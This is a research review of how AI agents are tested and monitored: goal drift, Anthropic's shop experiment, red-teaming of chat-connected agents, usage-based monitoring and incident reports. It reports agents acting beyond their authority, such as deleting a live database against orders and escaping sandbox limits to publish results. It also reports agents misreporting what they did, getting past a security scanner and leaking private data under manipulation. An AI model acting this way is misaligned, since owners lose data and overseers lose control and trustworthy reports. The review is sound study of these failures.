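That figure is only an illustration, because the straight line doesn't hold everywhere. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight line. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, while the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this flat range, where a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

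A 50% success rate also combines consistent failures with occasional ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator can learn to avoid the tasks that always fail, but any attempt at the mixed ones may still fail.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues seem to contradict this because they measure whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors will finish more long tasks, but it may still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The two groups also used different tasks.

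Measurements of newer models are less certain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

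Results were worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies may also be harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He is a critic of those forecasts, but his explanation fits METR's finding that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

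Time horizons measure whether agents complete tasks and don't account for damage they cause in the process. The agent that deleted the retailer's orders would have passed if the only criterion had been the speed of the sales report.

### Drift from the assigned goal

In a long task, an agent can also gradually stop pursuing its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift. They tested for it by placing competing goals in the agent's environment and by having the agent first pursue a different goal as a means to its main one.

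A drift score needs a baseline, because an agent can make a poor choice without having changed its goal. For example, a purchasing agent might have to buy from low-emission suppliers, but only after a month of raising money in any way it can. After that month, it places 30% of its orders with high-emission suppliers. If an agent that never had the fundraising goal places 10% there by mistake, the drift is 20 percentage points.

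All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift from their goals more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure from competing goals, though some drifted much less than others. Follow-up experiments suggested that this happens because agents become more prone to repeating patterns as their context grows. An instruction such as "never delete orders" appears once at the beginning, and thousands of the agent's own actions accumulate after it. An agent could therefore follow a corrected instruction in a short test but follow it less reliably later in a long session, much like the forgotten instructions that OpenAI has reported.

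*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on these experiments using the original team's published code, and argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

Simulations suit this research because an agent's progress toward its goal is easy to score. In ordinary office work, researchers often can't tell whether an agent that changed course was drifting from its goal or responding sensibly to new information.

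### A shop run by an agent

Andon Labs, the AI safety company that built Vending-Bench, worked with Anthropic to test the same idea in the physical world. For about a month in 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered goods and dealt with customers over Slack, while people filled the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Can Claude run a small shop?* reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

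An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius accepted the criticism and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Someone had noticed the problem early and the losses were small, but an employee's complaint could not change the model's training as a helpful assistant, which Anthropic suspected was the underlying cause.

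Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a longer second attempt. Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it better tools. They also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions.

| Failure in the first phase | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Inventory system that always shows what each item cost | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared |
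| Hasty quotes | Required check of price and delivery time before each offer | Higher prices and longer but more realistic waits |
| Discounts and free items | AI manager and firmer instructions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes. The manager was less successful, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Unlike discounts, the refunds and credits gave up the whole price of an item. A developer who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

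Several changes overlapped, so the results don't show how much each one helped. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which made any fix for discounts look more effective.

Employees then tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, so the people running the experiment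 had to take back control.

Checking prices and delivery times would not have prevented any of these three failures. Each began with Claudius going along too readily with what people told it, as it had with the discounts. The repairs improved ordinary sales, but the same tendency caused new failures elsewhere. People caught them in time, partly because the customers were AI researchers looking for mistakes. When the novelty wore off and fewer employees tried to trick the shop, Anthropic handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found more ways to get free goods.

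### Lasting memory

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks needs notes. Claudius used them to record balances and expected income. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with a person at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this story to employees and returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

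In this case the false note accompanied a return to normal behaviour. At the retailer, a note such as "finance no longer needs the orders of inactive customers" could instead cause a mistake to continue after the instructions change.

Some agents can also change their own instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, stores an agent's instructions, daily logs and long-term memory in text files that the agent can edit. If an owner adds a rule to correct the agent, the rule lasts only as long as the agent leaves it in place.

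Neither Project Vend nor the OpenClaw experiment described below isolates the effect of memory. A direct test would be simple but slow. Researchers would give several copies of an agent the same weeks of work, erase the notes of half of them every night, and compare the results.

### Two weeks of attempts to break agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran each OpenClaw agent on a separate virtual machine with its own email account, file storage and command line. They connected the agents to one another and to people through the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software faults, so the agents did not work independently for the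 full two weeks.

In the first case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash (the person responsible for it) asked it to keep a fictional password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests, it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, wiped its local email software, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still on the provider's server and had to reinstall the software by hand.

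The request for confirmation did not help, because Ash asked the wrong person. A monitor that relied on Ash's report would have recorded a success, since only the mailbox showed that the email was still there. Shapira and colleagues observed the same mismatch between what was reported and what had actually happened in several cases.

Other failures involved private information. A researcher who claimed to be in a hurry persuaded Ash to send him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number and bank details, when asked for it. A new filter against requests for social security numbers would have blocked only the request that Jarvis had already refused.

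The agents did refuse some harmful requests. They would not hand over their configuration files, and one declined a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches. They set out to find vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They did not estimate how often agents fail. The agents also had unusually wide permissions and ran on early software. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen with current models, but an operator can't use it to calculate the risk.

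### Agents influencing one another

A mistake can spread when agents read each other's messages. Shapira and colleagues report that agents passed on unsafe practices and circulated damaging claims about others. Agents also helped each other by coordinating their response to a suspicious request. Ash described the email incident on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had given it to Ash.

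In Project Vend, a longer experiment, Anthropic intended the manager agent, Seymour Cash, to correct the shopkeeper, Claudius, but both ran on the same model and neither caught the problem with the onion contract. This is the problem of two monitors with the same blind spot, except that these two also talked to each other. Some nights they exchanged increasingly grand messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, and Anthropic attributes part of its success to a clear division of work. Because the manager and the shopkeeper shared a model, the experiment can't show whether a manager built on a different one would have been stricter.

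Anecdotes like these show that agents affect one another. This became a practical concern in 2026, when agents at OpenAI coordinated without permission. To measure the effect, researchers need to know what an agent would have done alone. In a small group, they can remove one agent and rerun the same task several times, because results vary between runs. This is impractical on an open platform like Moltbook, where 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks and nobody controls them all.

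### Other languages and impossible tasks

Rabanser and colleagues include translation among the changes that a robust agent should withstand, but they reworded instructions in their experiment instead of translating them. Since rewording alone affected many models, a developer should not assume that an agent tested in English will behave the same way in Swahili. Monitors' miss rates could also change with the language. Testers can already measure these effects by translating a set of tasks and running it again.

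Testers can give an agent an impossible task to see whether it admits that it cannot do it. In programming, they can use problems with incorrect tests, like those in *Shallow Beliefs*, but that study used them to train a model to cheat, not to measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Ash's attempt to delete an email without the necessary tool and Claudius's promise to deliver products in person are more natural examples. Both agents claimed to be able to do something they could not, when they should have admitted that they couldn't. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. Tests are also harder to construct outside programming, because people may disagree about whether a task is impossible.

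### Where the gaps come from

Some of these gaps exist because the experiments are expensive. Running each task five times for 15 models on the two benchmarks takes more than 14,000 runs, before any changes to the tools or instructions. Even then, a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear on any given task. With more money, researchers could do more runs, translate the tasks, or set up several copies of a shop that differ in only one respect.

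Other gaps would remain even with unlimited money, because researchers lack a good way to score the behaviour. Experts can grade a research plan, but they take a long time and don't always agree, and there is no obvious baseline for an agent whose job changes every week.

| Behaviour | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency between runs | Rabanser and colleagues: 15 models, five runs per task | Cost: rare failures need far more runs |
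| Success at high reliability | METR: 50% and 80% horizons | Cost: a 99% horizon needs many more short tasks |
| Work that needs judgement | Kinniment and colleagues: open-ended research tasks | Method: no automatic way to score quality |
| Goal drift | Arike and colleagues: agents with competing goals | Method: no clear baseline in open-ended jobs |
| Lasting memory | False notes in Anthropic's shop | Cost: weeks of work with and without memory |
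| Repairs over several months | Second phase of Anthropic's shop | Cost: parallel shops that differ in one change |
| Influence between agents | Cases from Shapira and colleagues | Method: no way to rerun an open network |
| Less-tested languages | Effects of rewording in Rabanser and colleagues | Cost: translated tasks and qualified graders |
| Impossible tasks | Ash's email, from Shapira and colleagues | Method: hard to define outside programming |

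## Usage records and surveys of practice

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) checked a daily sample of 8,000 trajectories from Meta's coding agents for misbehaviour. The sample was a tenth of the traffic, so the agents produce about 80,000 trajectories a day, more than five times as many runs as Rabanser and colleagues needed for their whole reliability experiment. Ordinary work supplies realistic tasks, but nobody labels the results, so a harmful session can look successful in the logs. For example, the retailer's log of the session that deleted the old orders shows a finished task, a report that runs ten times faster and a satisfied engineer.

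### Who can see what

No single party sees everything that an agent does and everything that follows from it.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The company using the agent | The damage, and the agent's steps if it keeps logs | Whether other companies had the same failure |
| The developer of an agent product | Whole sessions from many customers | What happens later in a customer's business |
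| The developer of a model that others build on | Single tool calls from thousands of customers | Which calls belong to the same task, and who reviews the result |
| Outside researchers | Whatever developers publish | The sessions themselves |

Anthropic sells its own agent, Claude Code, and also sells access to its models through a public API that other companies' software can call. It has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. A monitor that needs an agent's whole session can therefore work on Claude Code but not on most agents that other companies build with Claude.

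### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, along with Claude Code sessions, using about 500,000 sessions for some questions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the material, so Claude classified it and they saw only aggregate results.

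People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

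That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

More interruptions don't mean that people catch more dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was danger as such, although "doing too much" may include some overeager actions. It isn't possible to tell from the usage records whether watching and interrupting makes up for the loss of attention that Anthropic measured in its paid testers.

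People supervised harder tasks less closely. On the API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude partly compensated by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request, as the retailer's agent should have done with "old orders". Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

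Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Their length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions had changed as well as the models' ability.

About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a day would take about 8,000 irreversible ones. The estimates are rough. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. It judged each call without seeing the rest of the task, and it could not tell real work from security tests, which probably account for some of the riskiest actions. Its judgements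 of reversibility must often have been guesses, since a deleted table is recoverable only if somebody kept a backup.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. It is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code to see whether it works, whereas reviewing an agent's legal or financial work can take as much expertise as doing it. The approval figures also date from before Claude Code made its classifier the default. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool.

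### Failures that show in users' reactions

Developers can search usage records for kinds of failure they had not thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this with ChatGPT conversations. The approach relies on people reacting when a model fails them, even if they don't report it or don't quite know what went wrong.

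Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, first search for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. They then check whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, they group similar cases to reveal patterns. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine. It does not train ChatGPT to improve users' moods, because that might teach it to flatter people.

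Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. One case closely resembles the retailer's. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT chose entire rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all the data. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it and complained. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours while it gave delivery times and reported progress.

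The judges also detected differences between models that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5 having a cooler tone and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many unknown failures the judges miss. Sheahan tested the judges on conversations that human experts had rated. As judges, GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, mainly because the newer models found more of the real problems. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would be a bigger burden in practice.

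A doubled rate of violations is a good reason to start with conversations where the mood worsens, but most violations may still be in the others. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only the conversations where the mood worsens would find at most 200 violations and miss the 900 in the rest.

The method is weakest when the user is content and someone else is harmed. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", OpenAI found one possible scam only because the user mentioned their own distress in messages asking another person for money, and the judge classified this as a worsening mood.

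This matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent that runs every night may have no user present, and the people it harms may never write to it. At the retailer, the engineer was satisfied, but the finance clerk complained to the database administrator rather than to the agent. To trace that complaint to the agent, the retailer would have to link the agent's logs to complaints from the rest of the business. The model's developer couldn't do this because it never sees those complaints.

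### Wink: correcting agents in production

Wink does on real work what LivePlan did on benchmarks: it tries to put a coding agent back on course during the task. At fixed intervals, Meta's system sends the trajectory so far to a language model, which looks for three kinds of trouble:

- specification drift, in which the agent ignores instructions or makes changes that nobody requested;
- reasoning problems, mainly endless loops;
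- repeated tool failures that the agent doesn't correct.

When it finds one, it writes advice, and the harness inserts the advice into the agent's conversation without showing it to the user. The agent doesn't wait for the check, so Wink adds no delay but also can't stop an action. At the retailer, its advice would probably have arrived after the deletion.

Nanda and colleagues built their categories of agent problems from hundreds of trajectories that engineers had marked with "Dislike". They then ran classifiers on about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of use, before any correction, and found problems in 29%. In 16% the agent had not followed instructions, in 14% it had repeatedly misused its tools, in 7% it had made unrequested changes and in 5% it was stuck in a loop. Some trajectories had more than one problem. They tuned the classifiers so that at least 80% of flags would be correct,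 but they report no miss rate, so the true share could be higher or lower. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often, in 3.6% of trajectories instead of 2.2%.

In the main trial, Wink was on for half of live traffic and off for the other half for 15 days. In a smaller comparison, Wink either detected problems silently or also gave advice.

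| What they measured | Without Wink's advice | With Wink's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a single intervention | No comparison | 91% |
| Recovery where several interventions were needed | No comparison | 79% |
| Checks that found misbehaviour (smaller comparison) | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Tool calls that failed (15-day trial) | 5.29% | 5.07% |

The recovery rates are far more impressive than the trial results but are weaker evidence. They come only from the half of the traffic that had Wink, so they don't show how many agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents recovered before late advice arrived. A language model judged whether an agent had recovered, using only the next 15 steps. When the team checked several dozen of its verdicts by hand, about 86% of the claimed recoveries were correct.

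The 15-day trial avoids these problems because it compares similar groups. Failed tool calls fell by 4.2% in relative terms, the text the model processed per session by 5.3%, and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. Sessions also seemed to get about 4% shorter, but that could have been chance.

These averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong, which explains only a little of the gap. Even if the whole reduction in engineers' interventions came from the 29% of trajectories with trouble, the reduction among them would be at most about 14%, assuming they needed at least as much help as the others.

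The effect is small, but it is valuable evidence because the trial used real tasks at a large company and counted both the tasks Wink rescued and those it spoiled. The calculation by Vasudev and colleagues showed that counting both is essential. Wink seems to have done more good than harm by the trial's measures, but they do not show whether the agents' work was correct or whether it damaged anything. An agent could delete the wrong orders while using little text, making no failed tool calls and needing no help from an engineer.

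Wink failed most often because the agent ignored the advice, which happened in 37% of the unsuccessful cases the team examined by hand. In another 22%, the agent stopped before finishing.

### Three faults that went unexplained for weeks

Even a failure that thousands of users notice can take weeks to identify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the systems that run its models made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year, although the models themselves had not changed.

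On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer texts. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

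Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. A fault like this can be hard to see in the overall complaint rate. If 2% of ordinary requests lead to a complaint and the fault doubles that to 4%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.016% when the fault affects 0.8% of requests, and to 2.32% when it affects 16%. The fault may still be obvious to the people affected. Some users had a much worse time than others because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

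Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

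The third fault followed an attempted repair. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 after finding that its systems sometimes dropped the most probable word. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in another company's software, which the workaround had been hiding. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes applies here, although it was reasonable to try to replace a patch with a proper solution.

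Correcting the faults was straightforward once Anthropic understood them. It reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September. On 4 September, 30 days after requests began to be misdirected, it deployed a fix that had reached every platform by 18 September. It also reversed the change behind the third fault, first for one model and then for others. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status log, records on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put remedies in place. Anthropic says specific reports from users helped it isolate the problems, and it decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

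About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Repairing the servers did not fix any flawed code they had already accepted into their projects.

Better records can help developers find the cause of an agent's failures faster. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how users complained that Anthropic's research agent missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the agent had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool. After the team began recording each step in production, it could locate the failures and fix their causes. Ge and colleagues also reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, and found that controlled tests were common but evidence from real work or long operation was more limited.

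### What practitioners find hard to monitor

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects views from many organisations, whereas individual companies' accounts don't show whether others have the same difficulties. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers published up to June 2025. Two reviewers sorted workshop remarks and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

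| Category | What it asks | Difficulties that people raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers to compare its output with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operation | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many systems |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results? | Developers know little about who uses it and what they want |
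| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Rules keep changing; few organisations track violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Harm may be spread thinly over thousands of people |

Several difficulties apply to every category. The most basic is that organisations have no agreed standards for monitoring. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it and how to respond to odd results. Logs that would help with diagnosis may contain personal data that a company can't legally share. Monitoring long agent tasks is expensive, and customers may not pay for it. Some participants saw little incentive to report incidents.

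Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other over time. Anthropic's study of approvals and interruptions is an early attempt to measure this.

The report is a good list of obstacles but can't show how common they are. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, kept notes instead of recordings, and did not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well. The report also covers generative AI in general, and most of its sources predate the rapid spread of agents in late 2025. One unresolved question is who must fix a problem once someone finds it. In the retailer's case, the model's developer, the maker of the harness and the database administrator could each reasonably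 say that another was responsible.

### What developers disclose

Outside researchers have to rely mostly on published documents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each one, such as its tools, approval requirements and safety tests. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%).

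The AI Agent Index website reports that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 agents had no known third-party testing. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Testing the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and permissions.

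Missing information doesn't prove that a company does nothing, since a developer may test carefully and publish nothing. Undisclosed tests are still of little use to a customer choosing an agent. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, but only four offered substantive comments.

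The index also shows how supervision can weaken after setup. In business software, people usually design an agent step by step, with close control over what it will do. Once deployed, the agent may start by itself whenever an email arrives or a record changes, with nobody watching. Anthropic's figures on interruptions come from coding sessions in which a person was present, so they are weak evidence about agents that run unattended. Nearly all of the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one family could appear in many products at once.

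Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers say much more about what their agents can do than about safety. The second edition used different selection rules and covered fewer agents in more depth, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved. Both editions exclude information that companies keep private, including undisclosed incidents.

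### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws could fill part of this gap, but the main ones for advanced AI concern severe harm. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
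| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Postponed in practice |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable models have had a duty to report such incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories firmer deadlines, from two days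 for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the duties for high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.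 The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York's final law largely follows California's definitions but allows less time to report incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's start date as 1 January 2027.

These rules would therefore usually not require a report when an agent exceeds its permissions without causing damage. If an agent in real work took an access token to read Slack messages, as GPT-6 Astra did in simulation, but did not deceive its developer, the incident would not meet California's definition. In the EU it would count only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of people's right to data protection. Signatories to the EU code of practice also agree to report, within five days, serious cybersecurity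 breaches such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the detection delay. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, which limits what other developers can learn from them.

None of these duties on model developers would apply to the retailer, which only uses an agent. If it has customers in the EU, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, might apply. The regulation counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, and requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Customers who can no longer prove what they bought might have a case that their rights are at risk.

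## Incident investigations

Companies rarely have to publish what their agents did wrong, but several have released dated accounts, often after an outsider noticed the failure first. The dates show how long each failure went unnoticed, how long the repair took and when the public found out. Ordinary tests can't provide this information because the testers already know that a failure is coming.

### Undoing a model change and undoing an action

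On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse poor ideas. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. It released the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but none of the tests it relied on measured flattery.

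This is the easiest kind of repair after release, because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it before fully understanding the fault. Waiting longer would have exposed more people to the flattery, but it wouldn't have made the rollback harder. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

An agent's action is harder to undo. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Going back to an older model would not have recovered the records, so Lemkin needed to restore a backup. The agent told him that was impossible, but he tried anyway and got the data back. Like Ash's claim to have deleted an email, the agent's report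 was wrong, and Lemkin would have lost the data permanently if he had believed it.

Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the product would keep test databases separate from live ones. Separating them is a better correction than a firmer instruction, since the agent had just ignored a firm one. Unlike the return to the old GPT-4o, recovering the data was possible only while a backup still existed.

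### A repair made during limited use

OpenAI's work on its long-running model in 2026 is the best-documented case of successfully fixing a model after release. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, under monitoring, so OpenAI could pause access without disrupting customers. The published examples also include incidents that the pause came too late to prevent.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules call for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up, and then made the submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including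 one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked method did no harm, but a leak of sensitive data, such as a customer list, would have been just as impossible to recall.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, and it was open about this both in its reasoning and with the user. In response, OpenAI added a trajectory monitor that can pause the session.

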